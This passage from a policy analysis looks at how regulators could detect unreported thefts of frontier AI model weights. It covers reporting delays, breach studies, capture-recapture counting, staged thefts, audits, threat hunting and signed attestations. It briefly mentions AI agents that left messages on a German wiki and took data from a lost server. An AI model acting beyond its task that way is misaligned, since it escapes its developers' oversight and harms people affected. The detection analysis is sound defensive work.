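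Reports also arrive late. No regulator could see the invented theft of March 2027 until April 2028, so the lack of reports at the end of 2027 was weaker evidence that no theft had happened that year than a continued lack of reports would be several years later. Suppose developers eventually report half of all thefts, but only half of those reports arrive by the end of the year in which the theft happened. At that point q is effectively 0.25, and the chance of a theft is 7.7%. If there is still no report once the late ones have had time to arrive, the chance falls to 5.3%.

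Insurers have methods to account for the delay between a breach and its report. In *On the Evolution of Data Breach Reporting Patterns and Frequency*, Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2025) used the breach and notification dates that eight US states publish to estimate how many breaches had happened but not yet been reported. They found that delays were growing, and that the number of breaches was fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards. The method cannot count breaches that nobody will ever notice or report, because those breaches add no dates to the data.

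Avanzi and colleagues call the ratio of reported breaches to actual ones the "reporting propensity", which is the same idea as q. They argue that it is steadier in state records than in a widely used private database, so a trend in state reports better reflects the real trend. That is reasonable, but a steady propensity of 0.2 would produce the same trend as a steady 0.9, so the trend can't show what share of breaches is reported.

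### Studies of unreported breaches

To use the formula, a regulator would need a way to find q. Researchers have tried to estimate how many ordinary data breaches go unreported, but most of the breaches they can measure are ones that companies knew about.

US states have different breach notification laws for personal data. Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017), in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, analysed 1,502 breaches from 2014 and 2015 in a database kept by the Identity Theft Resource Center. For each state they compared the number of breaches with the number of organisations in five sectors. They assumed that organisations in the same sector were equally likely to suffer a breach in every state, and so attributed the remaining differences in reported breaches to the laws.

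States where the attorney general published the notification letters had 43% more reported breaches, and states where companies had to inform credit agencies had 34% more. Many states let a company stay silent if it judged that customers faced no reasonable likelihood of harm, and these had 21% fewer. Caps on fines and a right for customers to sue made no significant difference. The researchers' model predicted that if every state had adopted the stricter rules, there would have been 1,264 publicly reported breaches in 2015 instead of 781.

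Companies had noticed all 483 of the missing breaches. They told customers or an official about some of them, and the news went no further. For the others, they used the exemption and told nobody. The study doesn't cover breaches that companies would have hidden under any law. Bisogni and colleagues recognized that some breaches go undetected but didn't estimate how many. Their one clue is that retailers and other businesses reported far fewer breaches per company than other sectors did, and that a larger share of those were hacking. They took this as a sign that such companies were overlooking other kinds of breach, but thieves may have been less interested in those companies.

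The 21% figure is also uncertain, because the database assigns each breach to the state where the company has its headquarters, while the law that applies depends on where its customers live. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without the sectors that have the most multi-state companies, and reported that the direction of the results didn't change. In their figures, however, the effect of the exemption disappears when both finance and general business are excluded. If the effect is real, it suggests that letting companies judge harm for themselves removes about a fifth of reports, and a condition that somebody must already have died or been injured is much stricter.

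Some companies also hide serious attacks from their investors. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, summarises their study of attacks on US listed companies between 2010 and 2015. In the month after the news, share prices fell by an average of 0.72% for attacks that companies disclosed promptly and 3.56% for attacks that companies knew of but outsiders revealed. Investors may have been punishing the concealment as well as the damage, but a separate index based on the type and amount of stolen data also rated the withheld attacks as more severe.

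The three researchers estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors see a 40% chance that one has happened. This is not the share of attacks that companies hide. The researchers calculated it by doubling 0.72, the average disclosed loss, and dividing by 3.56. They doubled the average because they assumed that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, which makes the maximum twice the average.

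The researchers checked when each company first learned of its attack, so the companies had noticed every withheld attack in the study. In later work, Amir, Levi and Livne found significant trading by insiders in the month after managers learned of attacks they withheld, so someone at those companies evidently understood that the attacks mattered. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can observe the full extent of withholding, because their sample contains only attacks that eventually came out. The sample also omits attacks that the companies missed.

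Their result still matters for q, because if companies hide their worst attacks more often than minor ones, q for stolen weights may be lower than the average for all breaches. But high-tech companies were more likely to disclose, which the researchers attributed to a higher risk of lawsuits, and a private AI developer has no share price to protect by staying silent.

In the preliminary paper *Estimating Dark Figures of Crime*, Bellert, Günster and Kozbur (2026) try to estimate all the cybercrime against companies that is missing from police records in two Swiss cantons. They matched 1,285 incidents from St Gallen (2016 to 2023) and 360 from Zug (2016 to 2024) with a list of all the companies registered in those cantons.

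They treat each police record as the result of two hidden events, an attack and a report. Separating the two requires facts that affect one but not the other. They assume that working from home during the pandemic and being a retailer (and, in one version of the model, company size) changed a company's chance of being attacked. They assume that a company's legal form, a stock market listing and new data laws changed only its willingness to report.

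In an average month, 0.03% of companies in St Gallen and 0.01% in Zug reported an incident. The researchers estimate that attackers actually hit 10.8% to 17.9% of companies in St Gallen and 2.4% to 9.8% in Zug, depending on the version of their model. By these estimates, more than 99% of incidents in each canton would be missing from the records.

These estimates are hard to rely on, and Bellert and colleagues themselves advise caution. The highest estimate implies that the average company in St Gallen suffers an incident in about two months of every year, although most companies there have a single employee. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from 11% to 56%. The researchers also tested their assumptions about which facts affect only attacks and which affect only reports, and the assumptions failed by a wide margin. A listed company, for example, may be both a more attractive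 target and more likely to report an incident.

Even if the estimates were right, they wouldn't show why incidents are missing from police records. The model uses a single probability that an attack ends up in those records, so it can't separate companies that noticed nothing from companies that noticed and kept quiet. Most Swiss cybercrime cases are also fraud, where victims usually discover eventually that money or goods are gone. Someone who copies a developer's weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer has no such loss to notice.

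### Counting with two lists

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals there are when they can't see them all. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then later catch another batch and count how many are marked. Suppose they mark 50 fish, later catch 40, and find marks on 10 of those. A quarter of the second catch is marked, so the first 50 were probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake, which gives an estimate of 200.

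Bellert and colleagues note that economists have used the method to estimate the number of secret price-fixing cartels. For intrusions, the two catches could be two lists, such as the intrusions that companies found themselves and the ones that an intelligence agency learned of by spying on the intruders. If companies found 20, the agency found 15, and 5 were on both lists, the estimate would be 60 intrusions. The lists contain 30 different intrusions between them, so neither the companies nor the agency would have found the other 30.

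The method assumes that every intrusion had some chance of appearing on each list. Suppose there were also 40 intrusions by an intelligence service so careful that neither the companies nor the agency could ever detect them. The true total would be 100, but both lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 60. More searching by the companies or the agency would not reveal these intrusions, which are the ones that matter most for stolen weights.

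The two lists also have to be independent. If the agency tells a company about an intrusion and the company then adds it to its own list, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. Intruders who are easy to detect have the same effect because they tend to appear on both lists. Mandiant's split between intrusions that victims found and intrusions that outsiders reported can't be used for this, because it counts each case only under whoever discovered it first. The overlap is therefore always zero, and the formula would divide by zero.

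Statisticians have developed versions that allow for some of these problems, including links between lists. None of them can estimate the size of a group that has no chance of appearing on any list. For secret thefts of frontier weights, even a first list would be empty, because no cases are publicly known.

### Staged thefts

The most direct way to measure detection is to stage thefts and count how often the security team notices them. In the yearly log test, for example, an authorised tester would move a harmless file out of the weight store. Unlike the studies of real breaches, this count would include the attempts that nobody caught.

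Suppose the security team catches seven of ten test copies. The best estimate of its detection rate is 70%, but with so few tests the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% to 93%. Even if the team caught all ten, the interval would extend down to 69%. With 70 catches in 100 tests, it would narrow to about 60% to 79%. A developer would have to catch 29 out of 29 test copies to show, with 95% confidence, that it catches at least nine thefts in ten.

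The range of 35% to 93% can serve as the first step's probability in the earlier calculation. With an 80% chance of establishing the theft and a 50% chance that it meets the legal definition, q lies between 0.14 and 0.37. With p at 0.1, the chance of a theft in a silent year is then between 6.5% and 8.7%. If the law covered every theft, the same test results would put that chance between 2.8% and 7.4%. Testing is therefore much more informative to a regulator under a law that covers silent thefts.

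The part of the log test in which staff reconstruct the transfer would measure the second step. A regulator could check the legal step more easily by sending developers a description of a hypothetical theft and asking whether they would report it.

As with red-team exercises, the results apply only to attackers who behave like the testers. A test in which someone copies a file in two weeks doesn't show whether the security team would detect a spy who takes a year, and ten attempts by one team using one technique are closer to one test than to ten. The testers' contract probably forbids them to bribe an engineer or threaten a supplier. Their salaries and tools may be more like those of a criminal group than those of a leading state service. The security team may also become better at recognising the testers than other attackers.

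Suppose the developer catches 70% of thieves like the testers but only 10% of state spies, and that spies commit 80% of thefts. It would then detect 22% of all thefts. Under a law that covered every theft, a regulator that relied on the test result would put the chance of a theft in a year without reports at 4.7%, when it should be 8.4%.

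## Whether reporting duties make organisations look, and duties to search

Staged thefts can show how often a security team notices a theft, but they don't make the team notice more thefts. A reporting law could give a developer a reason to search its network. It could also discourage searching, because finding a theft would then bring burdens that an undiscovered theft would not.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

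A developer that never learns of a theft has nothing to report, so it may be tempted to look less.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled the same problem for companies that can pay to find out how much harm their products cause. If disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones, and customers can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or never ran the test. If disclosure is mandatory, a company can't hide a bad result, so the test is worth less to it and fewer companies pay for one. The public then learns everything companies know, but companies know less. Either rule can be better for society, because the extra good news that voluntary disclosure brings out may or may not outweigh the bad news that stays hidden.

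A hypothetical example shows how a reporting duty could discourage a developer from searching for intruders. Suppose a search of the weight store costs $2 million and has a one in ten chance of finding a spy. Finding the spy would save the developer $30 million by protecting its next model, so the search is worth $3 million on average and the developer pays for it. Now suppose a new law requires the developer to report any spy it finds, which would cost it $12 million in legal fees and lost contracts. Finding the spy is now worth only $18 million and the search $1.8 million on average, so the developer cancels it.

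Few executives would write down such a calculation. The effect is more likely to appear in small decisions, such as closing an alert early or asking an investigator to report by telephone. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people who work on breaches and found that lawyers often discourage investigators from writing full reports, because a court could order the company to hand them over.

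There is also evidence that some companies misstate when they learned of a breach. Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, studied 250 incidents that companies disclosed between 2010 and 2021. Company insiders' share sales rose sharply in the ten trading days before the date the company said it discovered the breach, then returned to normal. Similar companies without a breach showed no comparable rise. About 24% of the incidents had these extra sales, which averaged about $1 million and helped the sellers avoid a 4.8% loss over the next 180 days.

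Lin and She concluded that managers at some companies knew about the breach before the official date. These companies tended to report near the end of the legal period, and misstated dates seemed more common when a company faced a deadline. A share sale doesn't prove what the seller knew, so the 24% is not a count of false dates. Privately held AI developers have no public share trading, so researchers would lack even this clue.

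### Reasons to look anyway

Even without a legal duty, a developer has reasons to look for intruders. An intruder who stays longer can steal more, and the developer can't protect its next model from an intruder it hasn't found. These reasons are weaker for a model that an intruder has already copied.

Insurers and customers also ask about security. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. Travelers argued that the company had wrongly stated it required a second proof of identity at login, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. But insurers mainly worry about events they would have to pay for, and cyber policies commonly exclude the lost value of stolen trade secrets. Most customers care mainly about their own data, so they have little reason to ask who has read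 the weights.

Reporting laws can also help security staff get funding. In 2007 a law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed a small group of chief security officers, who said the early state notification laws helped them get executives' attention and introduce measures such as encryption and access controls. A chief security officer who can tell the board that a breach will become public has a stronger case for a bigger budget. This argument would be weaker under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, none of which would make a silent theft of weights public.

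### When audits can't tell concealment from ignorance

Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, built a model of what happens when a government enforces breach reporting with audits and fines. It has two identical companies and works as follows:

1. Each company decides how much to spend on preventing breaches. More spending makes a breach less likely, but each extra euro helps less than the one before.
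2. If a breach occurs, the company's own tools may miss it. In their examples the tools miss 20%, which they call optimistic, because in a 1999 test even the best tools caught only about 80% of attacks.
3. A company that notices the breach decides whether to report it. Reporting has a cost, R, which includes paperwork and damage to its reputation.
4. The authority uses the reports to warn the other company, which makes the attack less likely to spread.
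5. The authority audits some of the companies that reported nothing. An audit always uncovers a breach, and the company then pays R plus a fine, S.

A company that conceals a breach expects to pay the probability of an audit multiplied by R + S. It will report if that is at least as much as R, so the authority has to audit silent companies with a probability of at least

R / (R + S)

If reporting costs a company as much as the fine, the probability of an audit must be 50% for the company to report. Laube and Böhme applied this to Germany, which had 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees, and concluded that the authority would need to carry out more than 40,000 audits in each period. Without audits, no company in their model reports anything, however high the fine, because audits are the only way it can be caught. Real companies can also be exposed by employees, journalists or the police.

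Audits in the model can't distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that missed it, so both pay if they are caught. An authority could carry out fewer audits and raise the fine instead, but Laube and Böhme point out that this hurts companies that didn't know about their breach. If R is 1 and the fine is 1, the authority must audit half of the silent companies, and an ignorant company that it catches pays 2 (R plus the fine). If the fine is 9, one audit in ten is enough, but the company pays 10. The average cost to an ignorant company is 1 in both cases, but the higher fine concentrates that cost on fewer companies.

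Penalising companies that honestly missed a breach is unfair, but it keeps them looking. If auditors could recognise honest ignorance and excused it, a company that missed a breach would pay nothing, while one that found and reported it would pay R, so the company would do better not to look. An authority that punishes only deliberate concealment therefore recreates the problem that Polinsky and Shavell described.

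The model assumes perfect audits, which real ones would not be. If an auditor discovered only one in five hidden thefts, a developer would report only if the fine was at least four times the cost of reporting, even if the authority audited it every year. But there are few frontier developers, so an authority could audit all of them with far fewer than Germany's 40,000 audits.

Laube and Böhme found that mandatory reporting does the most good when attacks spread easily between companies, reporting costs little, the authority gives useful warnings and companies detect most breaches. The last condition is hard to meet for stolen weights. If companies miss 20% of breaches, even an authority that makes perfect use of every report leaves in place a fifth of the risk that spreads from one company to another.

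### What happens to spending on detection

The first model held constant the share of breaches that companies miss. In a follow-up, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, Laube and Böhme let companies divide a fixed budget between production, prevention and detection. They assumed that a breach costs a company 0.9% of its budget if it notices the breach and 50% if it doesn't, and that reporting costs another 1.1%. They also assumed that audits always take place and always uncover the breach.

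Without a reporting duty, companies in the model spend 15.1% of their budget on detection and 1.3% on prevention. With a duty and a fine of 1% of the budget, they spend 0.9% on detection and 15.5% on prevention when the authority's advice is just useful enough to justify the duty. Total spending barely changes, but companies shift it from detection to prevention because every breach now brings the cost of disclosure, whether the company or an auditor notices it.

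Higher fines raise spending on detection and leave prevention unchanged. A company avoids the fine if it notices and reports a breach but pays if it misses one, so a larger fine gives it more reason to look. With a fine of 5% of the budget, the model's formula gives detection spending of about 2%, which is more than with the small fine but still far below the 15.1% that companies spent without any duty.

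The size of these swings depends on the assumptions. Prevention and detection are almost interchangeable in the model, so a small change in their relative value moves nearly all the money from one to the other. Laube and Böhme found no studies to support any particular cost for an undetected breach, and wrote that evidence was lacking on how information sharing affects security spending. The direction of the effects is the useful result. A duty can shift money from detection to prevention, and higher fines for unreported breaches can add some spending on detection, provided auditors can find breaches the company missed.

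There is little real-world evidence on whether breach laws changed detection. *Information availability and data breaches* (Bisogni, 2020) used notification letters from 2014 to examine how quickly companies detected and announced breaches. Nearly every US state had a notification law by then, so the letters can't show how quickly companies would have detected breaches without one, and they leave out breaches that nobody detected. Mandiant's figures add little evidence, since the share of intrusions that victims discover themselves has risen and fallen since 2015 without a trend, even as reporting laws spread.

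A reporting duty therefore can't be relied on to improve detection by itself. Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would have no drawback if the government could also perfectly control how much information companies collect. Its actual control is limited. For instance, it requires bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, because regulators know too little to specify every useful test. Rules requiring AI developers to search for intruders would have the same weakness.

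### Knowledge a company should have had

Under HIPAA's rule on health records in the US, a breach counts as discovered on the first day that any staff member other than the culprit knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Reasonable diligence means the care that a sensible business would take to comply with the law in similar circumstances. The organisation must notify patients within 60 days of discovery.

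The same law requires health organisations to review their system logs regularly, so an organisation that missed a breach can't easily excuse itself by saying that nobody looked. In 2017 Memorial Healthcare System, a hospital operator in Florida, paid $5.5 million to settle a federal investigation. Somebody had used a former employee's login every day for a year to read patients' records, and Memorial had not been reviewing the access logs.

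In the invented theft, such a rule could make the reporting deadline start earlier. If a diligent developer would have checked each month that every read of the weights had an approved purpose, it would have noticed the theft by the end of April 2027. The deadline would then have passed almost a year before the engineer saw the strange log entry, and the developer would already be in breach of the law.

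This approach avoids both extremes in Laube and Böhme's model, because it punishes careless ignorance but not all ignorance. HIPAA's penalties also increase with the degree of fault, from violations that the organisation couldn't reasonably have known about to wilful neglect. But under this approach, a developer that finds an old theft must admit that it should have found the theft sooner, so it may be tempted to hide the discovery. A much lower penalty for developers that report late discoveries themselves would reduce that temptation.

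Imputed knowledge only gives the developer a reason to look for a theft; it doesn't itself produce a report. It has no effect when a theft is so well hidden that a diligent developer would have missed it. "Reasonable diligence" is also vague, although a minimum logging standard for weight stores would give courts a benchmark.

### Searches ordered from outside

Threat hunting means searching systems for intruders without waiting for an alarm. Since January 2021, CISA has had the legal power to hunt on the networks of US federal civilian agencies without notifying them in advance or getting their permission. CISA can therefore search even if an agency is unwilling to look or afraid of what a search might find.

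CISA has no such power over private companies, but it does hunt on their networks when invited. In July 2025, CISA and the US Coast Guard described a hunt at an organisation that runs critical infrastructure. They found no intruder, but they did find poorly protected passwords, and the logs were so incomplete that they couldn't carry out parts of their search. A regulator can therefore use the results of a hunt to judge how much weight to give a finding of no intruder.

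A regulator could require each frontier developer to admit an outside threat-hunting team once or twice a year, at a time the developer doesn't choose. Hunters see intrusions at many organisations, so they might recognise a method that one company's staff had never seen. They could also search the edge devices and virtualisation software where the BRICKSTORM intruders hid. But they would probably miss a thief who used a new method, and they would find little trace of one who had already left if the relevant logs had been deleted. Hunters who are on site may also not be the first to detect an intrusion. CISA's hunters were already at the State Department in June 2023, but the department's own alarm detected Storm-0558 before they did.

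If six specialists worked for eight weeks at $3,000 a day each, a hunt would cost $720,000. Two hunts a year would cost about $1.4 million, less than 2% of the reported cost of training GPT-4. The risk to the weights is a more serious objection than the cost, because hunters need wide access and a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit one. To reduce that risk, the developer could have its own staff accompany the hunters, and could give them logs and copies of disks but no permission to read the weights.

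False alarms would also take up staff time. Hunters will report many odd events, most with innocent causes, and a developer's engineers will have to explain them. The alternative is to leave the events unexplained, as OpenAI's staff effectively did with several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Looking beyond the developer's own network

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains a small duty to search. Measure 9.1 of its safety and security chapter commits signatories to reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases for information about serious incidents. Signatories must also make it easier for users, other companies and outsiders to report incidents to the developer or the AI Office.

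Outside sources have exposed incidents that a developer had missed or not disclosed, such as the messages that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki. They also revealed the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models. A signatory that took Measure 9.1 seriously might find a similar leak, a criminal offering its model for sale, or a research paper on a service that behaves suspiciously like its own model. It would not find a copy that an intelligence agency kept on its own machines.

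The code's drafters recognised that investigators need records from before an incident, and warned in one recital that the relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a signatory learns what happened. Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep incident documentation for at least five years. But it covers only the information they gather under the reporting commitment, so it does not replace a rule on keeping ordinary access logs.

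The chapter's security appendix comes closer to a duty to search the developer's own systems. It calls for intrusion detection tools on the company's devices and networks, a security team to monitor their alerts, and regular testing by people who try to break in. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same aims. Such monitoring should catch ordinary intruders but is less likely to catch those who use valid passwords or hide on devices that can't run the tools.

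The code also sets a modest minimum for the outside attackers that signatories must guard against. It covers non-state groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. This is close to RAND's description of a criminal syndicate and far below a leading intelligence service. Signatories must also consider other attackers they expect, which may include foreign spies, but the code gives no comparable definition of what a state could do.

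### Warnings from intelligence agencies

An intelligence agency can learn of a theft by spying on the thief, even if the victim's logs contain no trace of it. The newspaper de Volkskrant reported in 2018 that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had broken into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group, in 2014. The AIVD watched the group attack the US State Department and warned the Americans.

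A warning helps only if the victim acts on it. In September 2015 an FBI agent telephoned the Democratic National Committee to say that Russian hackers had got into its network. According to the New York Times, the call went to a technical support contractor, who wasn't sure the caller was from the FBI and found nothing in a brief search. The committee's leaders didn't learn of the problem for about seven months.

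US intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn people whom somebody intends to kill, seriously injure or kidnap. Like the state AI laws, this duty was written to address physical harm, so it does not cover a stolen model. Governments could require agencies to warn a developer of a suspected theft within a fixed time, unless a senior official records a reason not to. The developer would have to name a contact with a security clearance, investigate the warning and reply to the agency.

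Such a duty could reveal thefts that no search of the developer's systems would find. But agencies protect their sources, and a warning could tell the thief that somebody is watching. Officials would probably use the exception often, especially if they valued the agency's access to the thief more than a prompt warning. The duty would also help only if the agency had detected the theft.

### Signed statements of what was searched

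Developers could also be required to report regularly on their searches, whether or not they found anything. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will run the state's new office for AI developers, already has a similar rule for banks and insurers. Every year the chief executive and the head of information security must sign either a statement that the company materially complied with the department's cybersecurity rules or an acknowledgement of where it did not. The company must keep the supporting records for five years.

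The department's examinations have also uncovered intrusions. In 2020 its examiners found evidence that someone had broken into an employee's email account at the mortgage lender Residential Mortgage Services in 2019. The lender had noticed the intrusion but had not properly investigated whose data was exposed or told the department. It paid a $1.5 million penalty in 2021. Reporting laws often miss incidents like this one, which staff notice but don't pursue.

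A signed statement about weights should be specific enough for somebody to check. It could list:

- the systems that the developer searched, and the share of its machines they represent;
- the logs it used, the dates they covered and any gaps;
- how many reads of the weights it matched to an approved purpose, and how many it could not;
- the kinds of theft that it could not rule out, with reasons.

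The developer in the earlier example, whose servers read the weights 143 times a day, would have to account for about 52,000 reads a year. If it explained all but 45, the regulator could ask about those 45 and compare the number with other developers' figures. A developer that reported no unexplained reads year after year, while its competitors each reported dozens, would deserve a closer look. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains a modest version of the last item, since signatories must record in an incident report which required information they don't yet have.

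Such statements could easily become a formality, with lawyers copying last year's text. Requiring numbers makes copying harder, and the outside custodian of the logs could check some of them. Signing also makes an individual responsible, which gives executives who might otherwise have stayed ignorant a personal reason to ask what the security team looked at. But executives could still sign an incorrect statement in good faith if a spy were well hidden, and the regulator would learn only how thorough the unsuccessful search had been.

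### Reporting access without proof of theft

HIPAA also has a rule for cases where evidence is missing. If somebody gains access to patients' records without permission, the law presumes a breach. The organisation must then notify unless it shows a low probability that the data was compromised, after considering the kind of data, who had access, whether they actually saw or took it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

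A similar presumption for weights would require a developer to report any intruder who reached a system that holds or decrypts them, unless the developer could show that the weights had stayed inside. A developer with poor logs could then no longer avoid reporting, because it could not show that nothing had left. The presumption would also have applied to the lost server in OpenAI's summer, if that server had held weights, without anyone having to prove what the agents took.

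Regulators could receive many reports of events that turn out to be harmless, though probably far fewer from frontier AI developers than from banks. US banks and other financial businesses, such as casinos and money transfer companies, must report transactions on suspicion alone. They filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the government's 2023 financial year, and critics have long complained that banks report too much to protect themselves. If five frontier AI developers each had 45 unexplained reads a year and reported every one, the regulator would receive 225 reports, fewer than one per working day. Limiting the duty to confirmed intruders would reduce that further.

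Developers may still worry that a report of a suspicion will leak and damage them. The regulator could keep such reports confidential, and the law could state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does for serious incidents. The code also requires an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, which lets a developer report a suspicion early and correct the report later.

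These duties would work better together than separately. In the earlier example, thieves steal a developer's weights in 10% of years, and the developer notices half of the thefts and can establish 80% of those. Under a law that covered every theft, the chance that a theft occurred in a year without reports was 6.3%. Suppose that outside hunters also find 30% of the thefts the developer missed, that agencies warn it about 10% of the rest, and that it reports every suspicion without waiting for proof. Reports would then cover about 69% of thefts, and the chance of a theft in a year without reports would fall to 3.4%.

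The gain is smaller if the thieves are skilled spies. If the developer notices only 10% of their thefts, hunters find 5% of the rest and agencies warn it about 10% of what remains, reports would cover about 23% of thefts. The chance of a theft in a year with no reported theft would fall from 9.3% to 7.9%.
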